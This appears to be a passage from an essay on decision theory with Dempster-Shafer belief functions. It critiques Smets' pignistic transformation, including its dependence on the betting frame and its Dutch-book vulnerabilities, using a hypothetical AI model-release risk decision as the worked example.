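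This answer depends on knowing the chances. If you have no idea how G and J will decide who visits, you know only that one of two bodies of evidence applies. Smets's rule for this case multiplies the masses and takes unions of the sets. It puts 0.16 on {beer, coke} and 0.84 on all three drinks, and the pignistic transformation then gives beer 0.36, coke 0.36 and wine 0.28.

But you would also bet at 0.5 on each friend coming, and averaging with those weights gives 0.45, 0.30 and 0.25 as before. The linearity axiom does not rule out this disagreement, because it covers only mixtures with known chances. Smets can reply that all the bets must use one list of outcomes, fixed in advance, and that a single list of visitors and drinks would give consistent prices. The guarantee against sure loss then depends on the choice of that list.

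### Where the equal shares come from

Denœux and Shenoy (2019), in *An Interval-Valued Utility Theory for Decision Making with Dempster-Shafer Belief Functions*, describe the pignistic transformation as the only linear one. Strictly, it is the only one that satisfies linearity together with anonymity and the impossible-event axiom. Without anonymity, the other two axioms allow any rule that splits the mass on each set among its members in fixed proportions.

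In the release example, they require only that

P(catastrophe) = 0.001 + s × 0.100

where s is the share of the ignorance mass that goes to "catastrophe". Any s from 0 to 1 is allowed, so the result can be anywhere in the interval from 0.001 to 0.101. A rule that always gives "catastrophe" 5% of the ignorance mass satisfies both axioms. It puts the probability at 0.006, which is below the risk limit, so the developer should release. Anonymity sets s at 50%, which puts the probability at 0.051, and the developer should hold the model back. The decision in this case depends entirely on the axiom that Smets called technical.

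Smets assumes that axiom. In the 1989 paper, he proves anonymity for beliefs from the requirement that equivalent propositions get equal belief, then extends it to betting probabilities as a separate assumption. The extension adds something, because symmetry gives 0.5 for each side of the bent coin only if each outcome must also have a single probability. Someone who gives both heads and tails a belief of 0 and a plausibility of 1 already treats them alike without assigning 0.5 to either.

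Anonymity therefore has the same effect as the principle of insufficient reason, applied set by set. *Decision Making with Partially Consonant Belief Functions* (2012) calls this ironic, because people use belief functions mainly to avoid that ad hoc principle. Smets came close to the same point. When a real chance is known only to lie in some set, he bets on the average over that set, and *Belief Induced by the Partial Knowledge of the Probabilities* notes that a Bayesian who starts with a uniform distribution over all possible chances gets the same answer.

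Smets can defend anonymity by saying that the masses already include any reason to favour "safe". The mass left on the whole frame then favours neither outcome, so a 5% share would be a preference without a reason. This is a good argument against 5%, but it doesn't show that there is a reason for 50%, and someone who rejects the first premise can decline to choose a share.

The defence also assumes that the list of outcomes is the right one, since anonymity treats every outcome on it alike. If the developer split "catastrophe" into two kinds, equal sharing would give them a combined two thirds of the ignorance mass rather than half.

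### Denœux and Shenoy's criticism

Denœux and Shenoy call Smets' attempt to derive linearity from expected utility "quite technical and not very compelling", but they do not say which step fails. Their own theory is similar to his on this point. It gives each act an interval of utilities instead of a single number, but calculates both ends as mass-weighted sums over sets. The pignistic rule satisfies all their axioms except one. They therefore disagree with Smets mainly over how to value a single set when nothing more is known, which is the step where he uses anonymity.

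One of their complaints is that the pignistic rule has no parameter for a person's attitude to ambiguity. Many people would rather bet on a fair coin than on a bent one, whichever side they have to bet on, and the rule cannot represent this preference. If the complaint is that the rule describes human behaviour badly, it misses Smets' aim, because he says his approach is normative and concerns an ideal rational person. But some people who prefer the fair coin think their caution is rational. His argument's only reply to them is the sure-loss premise, which they can escape by using separate prices for buying and selling a bet.

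Their other complaint is that the rule can favour an act that is worse in every respect. Suppose that there are four possible states, that you know nothing about which is true, and that the prizes in dollars are your utilities:

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 | Possible prizes | Average over prizes | Average over states |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act 1 | 0 | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0, 1, 1,000 | 333.67 | 500.25 |
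| Act 2 | 0 | 0 | 999 | 1,000 | 0, 999, 1,000 | 666.33 | 499.75 |

Act 1 pays at least as much as Act 2 in every state, and more in two of them. But someone who applies the equal split to the list of possible prizes will choose Act 2. Denœux and Shenoy conclude that, under complete ignorance, only the best and worst prizes should matter. They admit that this is counterintuitive, since most people would prefer a prize of 0, 999 or 1,000 to a prize of 0, 1 or 1,000.

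Smets' own text contains a reply. He says that the probability belongs on the possible states of affairs, and that the list used for betting should separate any two items that could carry different stakes. Both acts are available here, and no two states have the same payoffs under both, so the list must contain all four states. The equal split then gives the averages in the last column, where Act 1 has the higher average. This holds generally, because if one act does at least as well as another in every state, its expected utility calculated over those states cannot be lower.

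Denœux and Shenoy treat two acts as equivalent whenever the evidence puts the same masses on their prizes. Smets's reply requires him to give up that principle. An act that pays 0, 1, 1 and 1,000 has the same three possible prizes as Act 1, and in both cases you know only that you will get one of them. Averaged over the states, however, it is worth 250.50, about half as much as Act 1. Smets therefore has to let the value of an act depend on how many states lead to each prize, even when there is no evidence about any of the states.

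## How the list of outcomes changes the probability

The number of states also affects the probability of catastrophe. Equal sharing divides the ignorance mass by the number of outcomes on the list, and someone has to decide how finely to divide them. Suppose the developer splits "safe" into several outcomes, according to how much customers would use the model after a safe release, and leaves "catastrophe" whole. The safety tests provide no evidence about demand, so the mass of 0.899 now sits on the set of all the safe outcomes together, and the 0.100 still covers everything. With k safe outcomes,

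BetP(catastrophe) = 0.001 + 0.100 ÷ (k + 1)

| Safe outcomes on the list | BetP(catastrophe) | Expected utility of release | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0510 | −4.10 | hold |
| 2 | 0.0343 | −2.43 | hold |
| 10 | 0.0101 | −0.01 | hold |
| 11 | 0.0093 | +0.07 | release |
| 99 | 0.0020 | +0.80 | release |

The developer should hold the model back if the list has ten levels of demand and release it if the list has eleven, even though nobody has run another test. Splitting "catastrophe" has the opposite effect. If the list has one safe outcome and three kinds of catastrophe, such as a cyberattack, a biological attack and loss of control of the model, the total probability of catastrophe is 0.001 + 0.075 = 0.076, and release has an expected utility of −6.6.

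Critics have long made this objection to the principle of insufficient reason, and it also applies to Smets' rule wherever a mass covers more than one outcome.

### Splitting an outcome leaves belief alone

Smets calls this kind of split a *refinement*. Each old outcome becomes one or more new ones, and each new one comes from a single old one. In his example, one circuit in a piece of equipment has failed. Factory A makes better circuits than factory B, so you have some reason to believe that the broken one came from B. Then you learn that A's circuits are green and B's are white or pink. The colours have nothing to do with failure, so Smets requires your belief in "green" to equal your earlier belief in "A", and your belief in "white or pink" to equal your earlier belief in "B".

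Smets gives no numbers, so suppose the mass is 0.6 on B and 0.4 on the two factories together. A has a belief of 0 and a plausibility of 0.4 both before and after you learn about the colours. But the pignistic probability of A is 0.4 ÷ 2 = 0.20 on the list of factories and 0.4 ÷ 3 ≈ 0.13 on the list of colours.

Belief stays the same because Smets' 1989 derivation takes as an axiom that equivalent propositions get equal belief. In the release example, catastrophe therefore has a belief of 0.001 and a plausibility of 0.101 in every row of the table above.

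This protection covers masses that are already assigned, but the list can still matter when someone first works them out. *Belief Induced by the Partial Knowledge of the Probabilities* describes a random process that picks A, B or C. You know that A has a chance of exactly 0.5, and that the other 0.5 belongs either entirely to B or entirely to C. Smets' method gives A a belief of only 1/3 on this list, but 1/2 if the list is just "A" and "not A". He admits that this may seem surprising. It also fits badly with the 1989 axiom, since you know the same things about A in both cases. Oddly, the pignistic probability of A is 1/2 on either list.

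### Wilson's theorem

*Decision-making with belief functions and pignistic probabilities* (Wilson, 1993) considers every refinement of the list to find how far the probability can move. As Denœux states the result, across all refinements an act's pignistic expected utility ranges from its lower to its upper expected utility, which are the smallest and largest values over the credal set.

With two outcomes the proof is short. Split "catastrophe" into j outcomes and "safe" into k.

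- The mass on "catastrophe" now covers the j kinds of catastrophe. Equal sharing divides it among them, and their shares add up to the whole mass again.
- The mass on "safe" goes entirely to the k safe outcomes.
- The ignorance mass covers all j + k outcomes, so the kinds of catastrophe together receive j ÷ (j + k) of it.

Adding these up gives

BetP(catastrophe) = Bel(catastrophe) + m(whole frame) × j ÷ (j + k)

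Since j and k can be any positive whole numbers, the last fraction can be any fraction strictly between 0 and 1. The probability can therefore come as close as anyone likes to any value between 0.001 and 0.101, and the expected utility of release to any value between 0.9 and −9.1. Neither can reach the ends of its range, because "catastrophe" and "safe" must each keep at least one place on the list.

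The same idea works with more outcomes. We can lower the value of an act by ranking its outcomes from best to worst and splitting them into 1, N, N² parts and so on. When N is large, nearly all the parts in any set come from its worst outcome, so equal sharing gives the set a value close to that of its worst outcome. The mass-weighted sum of these values is then close to the lower expected utility. Reversing the ranking brings the sum close to the upper expected utility.

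The theorem weakens the argument for equal shares, because the anonymity axiom constrains the developer only once something else has fixed the list of outcomes. The axiom rules out always giving "catastrophe" 5% of the ignorance mass, but someone who wants that result can still satisfy the axiom by listing one catastrophe and 19 safe outcomes, which gives the same probability of 0.006.

Wilson and Smets drew different conclusions from the result. Wilson considered the list "often, to a large extent, arbitrary" and thought it natural to look at all the refinements and the decisions they lead to, which is equivalent to using the lower and upper expected utilities directly. For the release decision, this gives a range that contains 0, so it does not settle it. Smets presented the theorem as a way to recover the credal set within his own model. He starts from beliefs and collects the betting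 probabilities for every possible list, which gives the credal set as a by-product. His reading is coherent, but a person who has to decide still needs one list.

### The guard and the two alarms

Smets accepted that betting probabilities depend on the list of outcomes, and he gave an example to show that this is an advantage. A guard in a power plant sees two unfamiliar alarms. According to the manual, the first means that circuit C is in state C1 or C2, and the second means that circuit D is in state D1, D2 or D3. The guard knows nothing else about either circuit, so he assigns all his mass for each circuit to its whole frame. His pignistic probability is 1/2 for C1 and 1/3 for D1. He then reads that C is in state C1 exactly when D is in state D1, so he has given two different probabilities to the same event.

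Smets sees no problem in this. The guard must give equivalent propositions equal belief, and he gives both C1 and D1 a belief of 0. The probabilities differ because they are for bets on different lists of outcomes. A Bayesian, who has only probabilities, must change at least one of the two numbers, and Smets asks which one and why.

A Bayesian can answer if they start with a single distribution over both circuits. The manual rules out three of the six pairs of states and leaves C1 with D1, C2 with D2, and C2 with D3. If all six pairs were equally likely at the start, each remaining pair now has a probability of 1/3, so C1 falls from 1/2 to 1/3 by ordinary updating. The choice of starting distribution is still arbitrary, and a different one could give a different answer. But once it is chosen, the Bayesian has a single probability for each event.

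The guard can lose money by giving the same event two probabilities. Suppose a trader sells him a ticket on C1 for 0.50 and buys a ticket on D1 from him for 0.33. The tickets pay out in the same circumstances, so the payoffs cancel and the guard loses 0.17. Zhou and Feng, in *Extend Transferable Belief Models with Probabilistic Priors*, retell the guard's story and cite a 1998 paper by Snow for the claim that separating betting from belief exposes Smets' model to Dutch books.

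Smets avoids this problem by requiring one list for all the bets, which he calls the *betting frame*. The person must separate outcomes that could carry different stakes and merge those whose stakes are always equal. Once a trader offers bets on both circuits, D2 and D3 can carry different stakes, so the frame has three outcomes, and C1 and D1 both have a probability of 1/3. The trader can't exploit the guard, but the guard's price for C1 has dropped from 1/2 to 1/3 because someone began taking bets on circuit D.

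### What the merging rule settles

Smets' rule resolves the problem in the table at the start of this section. If the only options are to release and to hold, then at every level of demand releasing gains 1 and holding gains 0. The eleven safe outcomes carry equal stakes, so the developer must merge them. The frame goes back to "catastrophe" and "safe", the probability of catastrophe returns to 0.051, and the developer holds. The developer must also merge three kinds of catastrophe if they are equally bad. A developer who follows the rule therefore cannot justify release just by making the list longer.

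The rule also answers an example in which Denœux splits an outcome for no good reason. An investor knows nothing about which of three economic scenarios will occur, and so compares stocks by their average payoff:

| | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 | Scenario 3 | Average | Average with scenario 1 counted twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock 2 | 49 | 70 | 2 | 40.3 | 42.5 |
| Stock 4 | 22 | 76 | 25 | 41.0 | 36.25 |

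Stock 4 is the best choice on the original list. Splitting the first scenario into "scenario 1 and there is life on Mars" and "scenario 1 and there is no life on Mars" makes stock 2 the best. If the investor then learns that there is no life on Mars, the extra state disappears and stock 4 is the best again. Under Smets' rule the investor never makes the split, since life on Mars doesn't affect any payoff. The example is a little contrived because it splits only one scenario. Splitting all three would double every column and leave the averages unchanged. A refinement matters only when it splits some outcomes more than others. Levels of demand do this naturally, because nobody would buy the model after a catastrophe, so that outcome isn't split.

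### An extra option can reverse the decision

The merging rule makes the frame depend on which options are available. The following calculation applies Smets's rule to the release example with made-up payoffs. Smets does not discuss this case.

Suppose the developer has a third option, which is to hold the model back and rent extra computers for a later one. The payoff from renting depends on how much demand the current model would have had if released safely, which the developer divides into eleven levels. Renting gains 0.5 at the highest level, loses 0.1 at the next level down, 0.2 at the one below that, and so on to 1.0 at the lowest. It loses 1.1 if release would have led to a catastrophe. Releasing the model and holding it back without renting have the same payoffs as before.

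Renting pays a different amount in each of the eleven safe outcomes, so they can no longer be grouped into one. The frame therefore has twelve outcomes, and the probability of catastrophe is 0.0093.

| | Highest demand | Ten lower levels | Catastrophe | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release | 1 | 1 | −99 | +0.07 |
| Hold | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hold and rent computers | 0.5 | −0.1 to −1.0 | −1.1 | −0.46 |

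With two options, the developer should hold. With three, it should release, even though the new option is the worst of the three and provides no evidence about safety. If the computer supplier withdraws the offer, the developer should hold again.

Discarding every option that is worse than another in every outcome wouldn't remove renting, because renting beats holding at the highest level of demand and beats releasing in a catastrophe. The developer could instead try to drop any option that won't be chosen, but finding out that renting is the worst option requires the longer list, and release is the best option on that list.

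Another idea is to compare the options two at a time, each pair on its own frame. This can make the preferences go round in a circle. Change one number, so that renting gains 6 at the highest level of demand instead of 0.5, which gives it an expected utility of +0.03. Then:

- Renting beats holding on the twelve-outcome frame, by 0.03 to 0.
- Releasing beats renting on the same frame, by 0.07 to 0.03.
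- Holding beats releasing on the two-outcome frame, by 0 to −4.1.

Another oddity arises if the developer, with the original three options, can commission market research first. Suppose the research shows which level of demand would follow a safe release, ruling out the ten other safe outcomes. The mass of 0.899 moves to the one that remains, and the ignorance mass now covers only that outcome and "catastrophe". The probability of catastrophe rises to 0.051, whichever level the research finds. Under the pignistic transformation, the developer should release today, despite knowing that release would be a mistake after any finding about demand. The same problem occurs in the Mars example, but here the merging rule doesn't prevent it, because demand affects a payoff.

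The problem also arises with only two options. So far, release has gained exactly 1 at every level of demand. Suppose it instead gains 0.95 at the lowest level, 0.96 at the next, and so on up to 1.05. The average is still 1, but because the gains now differ between levels, the frame has twelve outcomes and the expected utility of release rises from −4.1 to +0.07.

A similar thing happens with losses. Suppose there are two kinds of catastrophe and one safe outcome. If both catastrophes lose 99, the developer merges them, and release is worth −4.1. If one of them loses only 98, they stay separate and together take two thirds of the ignorance mass, so release is worth −5.7, even though one catastrophe is slightly less bad. The developer could treat nearly equal stakes as equal, but would then have to choose a threshold, and the decision could depend on it.

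### Why no rule for choosing the list fixes everything

Denœux describes a result by Kenneth Arrow and Leonid Hurwicz that explains why these problems recur. It concerns choices under complete ignorance, which is how equal sharing treats the mass on each set. The most relevant of its four conditions are the first two. First, deleting a duplicate state, in which every option has the same consequence as in some other state, should not change which options are best. Second, if a menu is shortened and its best option is still available, that option should still be best. The other two are that relabelling changes nothing and that the choice respects dominance, so it never favours an option over another that is at least as good in every state. Under some regularity assumptions, the four conditions imply that only the best and worst consequences of each option can matter.

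An average depends on more than the best and worst consequences, so it has to break at least one of the conditions. If the list stays the same for every menu, averaging breaks the condition about duplicates, as the investor's stocks show. Smets' merging rule removes the duplicates, but the list then changes with the menu, which breaks the condition about menus, as the developer's third option shows. Smets couldn't satisfy both conditions while keeping equal shares.

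Someone who thinks equal sharing is the right response to ignorance can reject one of the conditions. The condition about duplicates is easier to give up if the list reflects real structure. Three named suspects are three people, so it is reasonable to count them separately even if every available bet pays the same on two of them. Demand has no such natural unit, because it is a continuous scale that can be divided equally well into ten levels or eleven.

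### Choosing the list in advance

Denœux says that the choice of betting frame may be natural in some applications, but that the basis for it is not always clear. He calls it a "critical design issue, which is often overlooked". He also suggests that the pignistic rule may appeal to practitioners because it seems to have no parameter to set. By Wilson's theorem the frame acts as one, since changing it moves the value of an act over the same range as changing the pessimism index in the Hurwicz rule, which mixes the worst and best cases. Choosing a frame is harder to recognize as choosing how cautious to be than setting a pessimism index is, because the length of a list looks like a technical detail.

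The developer could fix the frame before seeing the test results or the list of options. This would stop anyone from adjusting the frame to get a particular answer, and for a real release it would matter who chose it. But fixing the frame early gives no reason to prefer one frame to another. Committing in advance to eleven levels of demand instead of ten would still change the developer's decision from holding to releasing.

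Zhou and Feng remove the dependence on the list by adding a prior probability distribution over the outcomes. They keep the original masses to represent the evidence. To get betting probabilities, they multiply the mass on each set by the set's prior probability, rescale the results to total 1, and derive the probabilities from these new masses. Splitting "safe" into eleven outcomes also splits its prior probability among them, so the total for "safe" does not grow with the number of parts. However, the developer must now supply a prior probability of catastrophe. A developer who has a good one has less need of belief functions, and for one who doesn't, the result depends on an arbitrary prior instead of an arbitrary list.

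More evidence reduces the problem without any of these devices. Changing the list of outcomes can move the probability only within the interval between belief and plausibility, so if both bounds are on the same side of the risk limit, every list leads to the same decision. One more independent strong test would not be enough. It would leave a probability of 0.0102 on the two-outcome list, which is above the limit, but splitting "safe" in two would lower this to 0.0069, which is below it. A second such test would lower the plausibility to about 0.004, and the developer could then release the model whichever list it used.

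## What the single probability leaves out and what the stored masses keep

Even when everyone agrees on the list of outcomes, a pignistic probability contains less information than the masses behind it. With three outcomes and no conflict, a mass function has six independent numbers and a probability distribution has two. With ten outcomes, the counts are 1,022 and 9. Smets' model keeps the masses for later use, so the case for it depends partly on how useful the extra numbers are.

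### Different masses, one probability

The pignistic probability of catastrophe in the release example is 0.051. Other masses give the same figure:

| | Catastrophe | Safe | Both together | Bel to Pl of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No ignorance | 0.051 | 0.949 | 0 | 0.051 to 0.051 |
| Release example | 0.001 | 0.899 | 0.100 | 0.001 to 0.101 |
| Most ignorance possible | 0 | 0.898 | 0.102 | 0 to 0.102 |

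In every row, release has an expected utility of −4.1, so the developer should hold. But the first row could describe a developer with a long record of similar releases, 5.1% of which ended in catastrophe, while the other rows could describe one with almost no evidence of danger and some gaps in its testing. The first developer needs a safer model, while better testing may be enough for the second.

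A low pignistic probability limits how much ignorance can lie behind it. Each outcome receives at least 1/n of every mass that covers it, where n is the number of possible outcomes, so its plausibility is at most n times its pignistic probability. With two outcomes, a probability of 0.051 means a plausibility of at most 0.102. With one catastrophe and 99 safe outcomes, a probability of 0.002 for the catastrophe is compatible with a plausibility of 0.2.

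Zhou, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Evidential Information Fusion on Possibilistic Structure*, call the set of all mass functions with the same pignistic probabilities and the same conflict mass an *isopignistic domain*. They also show how to get from one mass function in the domain to another by taking some mass off a set and dividing it equally among the subsets that have one member fewer. Every outcome's total share stays the same, so the pignistic probabilities do too. In the case of Peter, John and Mary, moving 0.06 from the whole frame to the three pairs of suspects, 0.02 to each, would lower Mary's plausibility from 0.20 to 0.18 but leave her pignistic probability at 0.087.

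If you keep moving mass down in this way until all of it is on single outcomes, you get the pignistic probabilities. The amounts moved along the way are the information that the conversion discards. In the murder case, 0.08 leaves the whole frame, 0.347 leaves {Peter, John}, 0.147 leaves {John, Mary} and 0.027 leaves {Peter, Mary}. Anyone who records these amounts can reverse the process and recover the masses. Zhou and colleagues call them the *commitment* part of a mass function. They store it with the conflict mass and a set of numbers computed from the pignistic probabilities alone, and use the three parts to combine sources that are not independent. The amounts constrain one another. In one of their examples, raising a single amount from 0.316 to 0.6 without changing the others produces negative masses.

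A common way to measure how far apart the members of such a family are is *nonspecificity*, which weights each mass by the logarithm of the size of its set:

N(m) = sum, over all non-empty sets A, of m(A) × log₂|A|

It is 0 for a fair coin and 1 for the bent coin that nobody knows anything about. Three members of the murder family, all with probabilities of 0.187, 0.727 and 0.087, compare as follows:

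| Masses | Bel to Pl of Mary | Nonspecificity |
|---|---|---|
| All on single suspects | 0.087 to 0.087 | 0 |
| From the evidence: 0.48 {John}, 0.32 {Peter, John}, 0.12 {John, Mary}, 0.08 all three | 0 to 0.200 | 0.57 |
| Nested: 0.54 {John}, 0.20 {Peter, John}, 0.26 all three | 0 to 0.260 | 0.61 |

The sets in the last row are nested, meaning each contains the one before. According to Zhou and colleagues, Dubois and others proved that the nested member is the least committed in its family. It is least committed in the sense that, for any group of suspects, it puts the most mass on sets containing that group. Its interval is not the widest for every suspect, since its belief in John is 0.54, compared with 0.48 from the evidence.

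With two outcomes, the pignistic probability and the nonspecificity together determine the masses, but with three outcomes they don't. A mass of 1/3 on each pair of outcomes has a nonspecificity of 1, and so does a mass of 0.631 on the whole frame with 0.123 on each single outcome. Both assignments give every outcome a pignistic probability of 1/3, but the plausibility of each outcome is 0.67 in the first and 0.75 in the second. A developer who wants to report one extra number beside the probability would therefore do better to report the plausibility of catastrophe than the nonspecificity, because the plausibility bears directly on the decision.

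### Conflict disappears as well

Suppose one source supports "safe" with mass 0.95 and another supports "catastrophe" with mass 0.9. The conflict mass is 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855. This leaves 0.095 on "safe", 0.045 on "catastrophe" and 0.005 on the whole frame, which add up to 0.145. The pignistic probability of catastrophe is

(0.045 + 0.0025) ÷ 0.145 = 0.33

The single probability looks like a moderate risk and doesn't show that two confident sources contradict each other. The interval doesn't show the conflict either. After rescaling, the belief in catastrophe is 0.310 and its plausibility is 0.345, a narrower interval than in the release example, where the sources hardly disagree.

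High conflict also makes the result sensitive to small changes in the sources' masses. If the first source supports "safe" with 0.99 instead of 0.95, the probability of catastrophe drops from 0.33 to 0.087. At 0.999 it drops to 0.0094, which is under the risk limit, so the developer should release the model even though the other source supports "catastrophe" with 0.9. Few people could justify 0.999 rather than 0.99 for a real safety test, and the conflict between the sources is a reason to doubt the higher figure.

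Discarding the conflict can still be the right thing to do. Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026), in *Every pooling rule has its world*, describe a process for which the pignistic probability is exactly correct. One AI model supports a claim and another opposes it. Each independently has decisive evidence with a probability equal to its mass. A model is right when it has decisive evidence and uninformative otherwise. They cannot both be right, so the simulation discards any draw in which both have decisive evidence and draws again. If neither has it, a fair coin settles whether the claim is true. With masses of 0.8 for the claim and 0.3 against it, the pignistic probability is 0.8289, and the claim was true in 0.8286 of the simulated cases.

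Tammet and colleagues also simulated 100,000 rounds of betting at even odds, in which a bettor divides all their money between the two outcomes in proportion to some probability. Bettors who used the pignistic probability did as well as anyone could without knowing the outcomes. Their wealth grew by 0.227 bits per round, where one bit is a doubling, compared with 0.171 for bettors who used the belief as the probability and 0.121 for those who used the plausibility. At these rates, a bettor who used the belief would have about a fiftieth as much money after 100 rounds as one who used the pignistic probability. Two rules that don't rescale for conflict lost money.

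The simulated process settles undecided cases with a fair coin, so the equal split is correct by construction. In the release example, nobody knows what settles the undecided cases. The simulations therefore confirm the formula under its assumptions, but they give no reason to think that real undecided cases split evenly.

The conflict mass is the share of draws that the simulation discards. For sources with masses of 0.95 and 0.9, the simulation would discard about 855 of every 1,000 draws, and the figure of 0.33 would describe the other 145. When the assumptions lead to most draws being discarded, at least one of them is probably wrong.

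This is a good reason to keep the conflict mass, as Smets did. It can mean that the sources disagree or, according to Smets, that the true outcome is missing from the list. Either would be a reason for the developer to investigate before using the 0.33. Smets also lists work with Ayoun from 2001 that uses the conflict mass to match sensors with the objects they detect, since strongly conflicting reports are more likely to come from different objects.

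### The same probability can react differently to new evidence

Suppose one developer knows that the chance of catastrophe is 50% and another knows nothing about it. Both have a pignistic probability of 0.5 for catastrophe, but the first assigns a mass of 0.5 to each outcome, "safe" and "catastrophe", while the second assigns all the mass to the set containing both. Both then run a test that supports "safe" with mass 0.8.

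- For the known chance, the test contradicts "catastrophe" with a product of 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, which becomes conflict. This leaves 0.1 on "catastrophe" and 0.5 on "safe", so the probability of catastrophe is 0.1 ÷ 0.6 = 0.167.
- For total ignorance, the result is simply the test's own masses, 0.8 on "safe" and 0.2 on the whole frame, so the probability is 0.10.

Anyone who had stored only the 0.5 could not tell which answer to give. A Bayesian who starts at 0.5 out of ignorance gets 0.167 in both cases. Smets can reply that a known 50% chance is strong evidence of danger, which the test has to overcome, whereas ignorance is not evidence of anything.

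The difference can change the decision. If the tests together support "safe" with 0.985, the probability of catastrophe is 0.0148 for the developer who knows the chance and 0.0075 for the one who began in ignorance. With a risk limit of 0.01, the first should hold and the second should release. But the evidence doesn't show that the second developer faces a lower risk, since the plausibility of catastrophe for that developer is 0.015, slightly higher than the first developer's probability. The second developer's probability falls below the limit because the transformation splits the uncommitted mass equally between "safe" and "catastrophe".

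In the release example, storing the masses makes little difference after good news but a larger one after bad news. After another test that supports "safe" with 0.8, the probability of catastrophe is 0.0102 from the stored masses and 0.0106 from a known chance of 0.051. After a report that supports "catastrophe" with 0.5, it is 0.138 from the stored masses and 0.097 from the known chance. The probability rises more with the stored masses because the 0.100 on the whole frame was never evidence for "safe".

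### Combining first or converting first

Suppose that two independent reports each support "safe" with mass 0.5. If the developer combines them first, the chance that both are uninformative is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and the equal split gives "catastrophe" half of it, 0.125. If the developer converts each report first, each gives "safe" a probability of 0.75, which is odds of 3 to 1. Bayes' rule, starting from even odds, multiplies these to get 9 to 1, so the probability of catastrophe is 0.100. The gap widens as more reports arrive:

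| Reports | Combine, then convert | Convert, then combine |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| 2 | 0.125 | 0.100 |
| 3 | 0.063 | 0.036 |
| 4 | 0.031 | 0.012 |
| 5 | 0.016 | 0.004 |

After five reports, a developer who combined the masses should hold and one who combined the probabilities should release.

Converting each report to a probability before combining them makes the reports seem stronger than they are. A report with a mass of 0.5 on "safe" is uninformative half the time, and the equal split fills that half with a guess. Applying Bayes' rule to the resulting probability of 0.75 then counts the guess as evidence, once for every report. Tammet and colleagues give the conditions under which multiplying odds is correct. Each probability must be calibrated, so that about 75% of the models with such a report are safe. The reports must also be independent given the truth and share the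 same starting probability of 1/2. The right-hand column would be correct if a developer had measured the 75% in that way, but it is wrong when the figure comes from splitting the uncommitted mass equally.

Early conversion can also raise the risk estimate. If the developer converts only the first report and then applies the second as a mass function, the probability of catastrophe is 0.125 ÷ 0.875 = 0.143, higher than either figure for two reports in the table. The conversion puts a mass of 0.25 on "catastrophe", and the second report removes only part of it. The order of conversion and combination matters for the pignistic transformation, but some other formulas, such as the plausibility transformation, give the same result in either order.

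### Peter, Paul and Mary

These examples favour keeping the masses, but a murder case from Smets and Kennes is harder to judge. A crime boss has to choose a killer from Peter, Paul and Mary, and throws a die to decide the killer's sex, with even for a woman and odd for a man. You know about the die but not the result, and you have no idea how the boss would choose between the two men. Your masses are 0.5 on {Mary} and 0.5 on {Peter, Paul}, so your pignistic probabilities are 1/2 for Mary and 1/4 for each man. You then learn that Peter has a perfect alibi.

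When Peter is ruled out, Smets' model moves the 0.5 on the two men to Paul, and Mary's probability stays at 0.5. A Bayesian who updates the pignistic probabilities instead gives Mary 0.5 ÷ 0.75 = 2/3.

Smets defends this kind of answer with an example about a broken circuit. Factory A makes green circuits and factory B makes white or pink ones. A sensor reports that the broken circuit is not pink. Smets thinks this gives you no reason to change your belief that it came from A. He accepts the Bayesian answer if someone picks a circuit at random and you bet on its colour, but he sees no random selection in the broken circuit story. The same reasoning applies to Peter and Paul, because nobody chose between them at random.

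The Bayesian answer depends on the chance, x, that the boss would have chosen Peter if the die called for a man:

P(Mary, given that Peter is innocent) = 0.5 ÷ [0.5 + 0.5 × (1 − x)] = 1 ÷ (2 − x)

When x is 1/2, this is 2/3. But nothing in the story supports setting x to 1/2, so the Bayesian figure rests on a guess. Smets' figure of 1/2 is the lowest possible value, which you get when x = 0, meaning you are sure that the boss would never have chosen Peter.

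Denying that x exists doesn't remove the difficulty. Even if chance played no part in the boss's choice between the men, he would have chosen one of them. If he would have chosen Paul, the alibi tells you nothing about the die. If he would have chosen Peter, the alibi shows that the die picked Mary. Smets' answer gives no weight to the second possibility. The Bayesian is therefore right that the alibi should raise Mary's probability if you think the boss might have chosen Peter, though 2/3 is not the only reasonable figure.

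Smets has a stronger argument when the new information concerns who was eligible. If you learn that Peter was never a candidate, you should return to the probability set by the die and give Mary 1/2, and a Bayesian would agree. Smets distinguishes these two kinds of information in the circuit example, but requires the same beliefs after both. Learning that factory B used no pink circuits in the equipment changes the general facts, while the sensor report concerns only the broken circuit. However, the sensor could have reported pink, and Peter could have had no alibi, so these results are evidence in a way that a correction to the list of candidates is not.

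### Sure losses across successive bets

The same feature of the updating rule allows a trader to win money from you. Snow (1998) made this argument against Smets' model in *The Vulnerability of the Transferable Belief Model to Dutch Books*. Smets used a probability for betting because it prevents a sure loss on bets made at one time, but philosophers have also applied the sure-loss idea to how beliefs should change over time (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Dutch Book Arguments*).

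The murder case shows how the loss arises. Suppose you know that the police will establish by tomorrow whether Peter is the killer. Today a trader sells you two tickets at prices that match your pignistic probabilities. One costs 0.50 and pays 1 if Mary is the killer. The other costs 0.125 and pays 0.50 if Peter is. If Peter is innocent, the trader buys back the Mary ticket tomorrow at your new price, which is still 0.50.

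| | Peter is innocent | Peter is guilty |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of both tickets today | −0.625 | −0.625 |
| Payment on the Peter ticket | 0 | +0.50 |
| Sale of the Mary ticket tomorrow | +0.50 | 0 |
| **Total** | **−0.125** | **−0.125** |

You lose 0.125 in either case. A Bayesian would avoid the loss by refusing to sell the Mary ticket tomorrow for less than 0.667.

The prisoners' puzzle, which Zhou and Feng work through with belief functions, gives a simpler example. One of three prisoners, a, b and c, has been chosen at random to be executed. Prisoner a asks the jailer to name one of the other two who will go free. The jailer answers truthfully, but nobody knows whom he would name if both were going free. The mass on a's execution starts at 1/3. If the jailer names b, the 1/3 mass on b's execution becomes conflict, and rescaling raises a's share to 1/2. The same happens if he names c.

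An onlooker who follows Smets' model will therefore sell a ticket on a's execution for 0.33 before the jailer answers and buy it back for 0.50 afterwards, losing 0.17 whichever name the jailer gives. The loss comes from how the model updates masses. A different betting frame wouldn't prevent it, because no ignorance mass is shared between a's execution and anyone else's. A Bayesian who thinks the jailer would pick at random keeps the probability of a's execution at 1/3.

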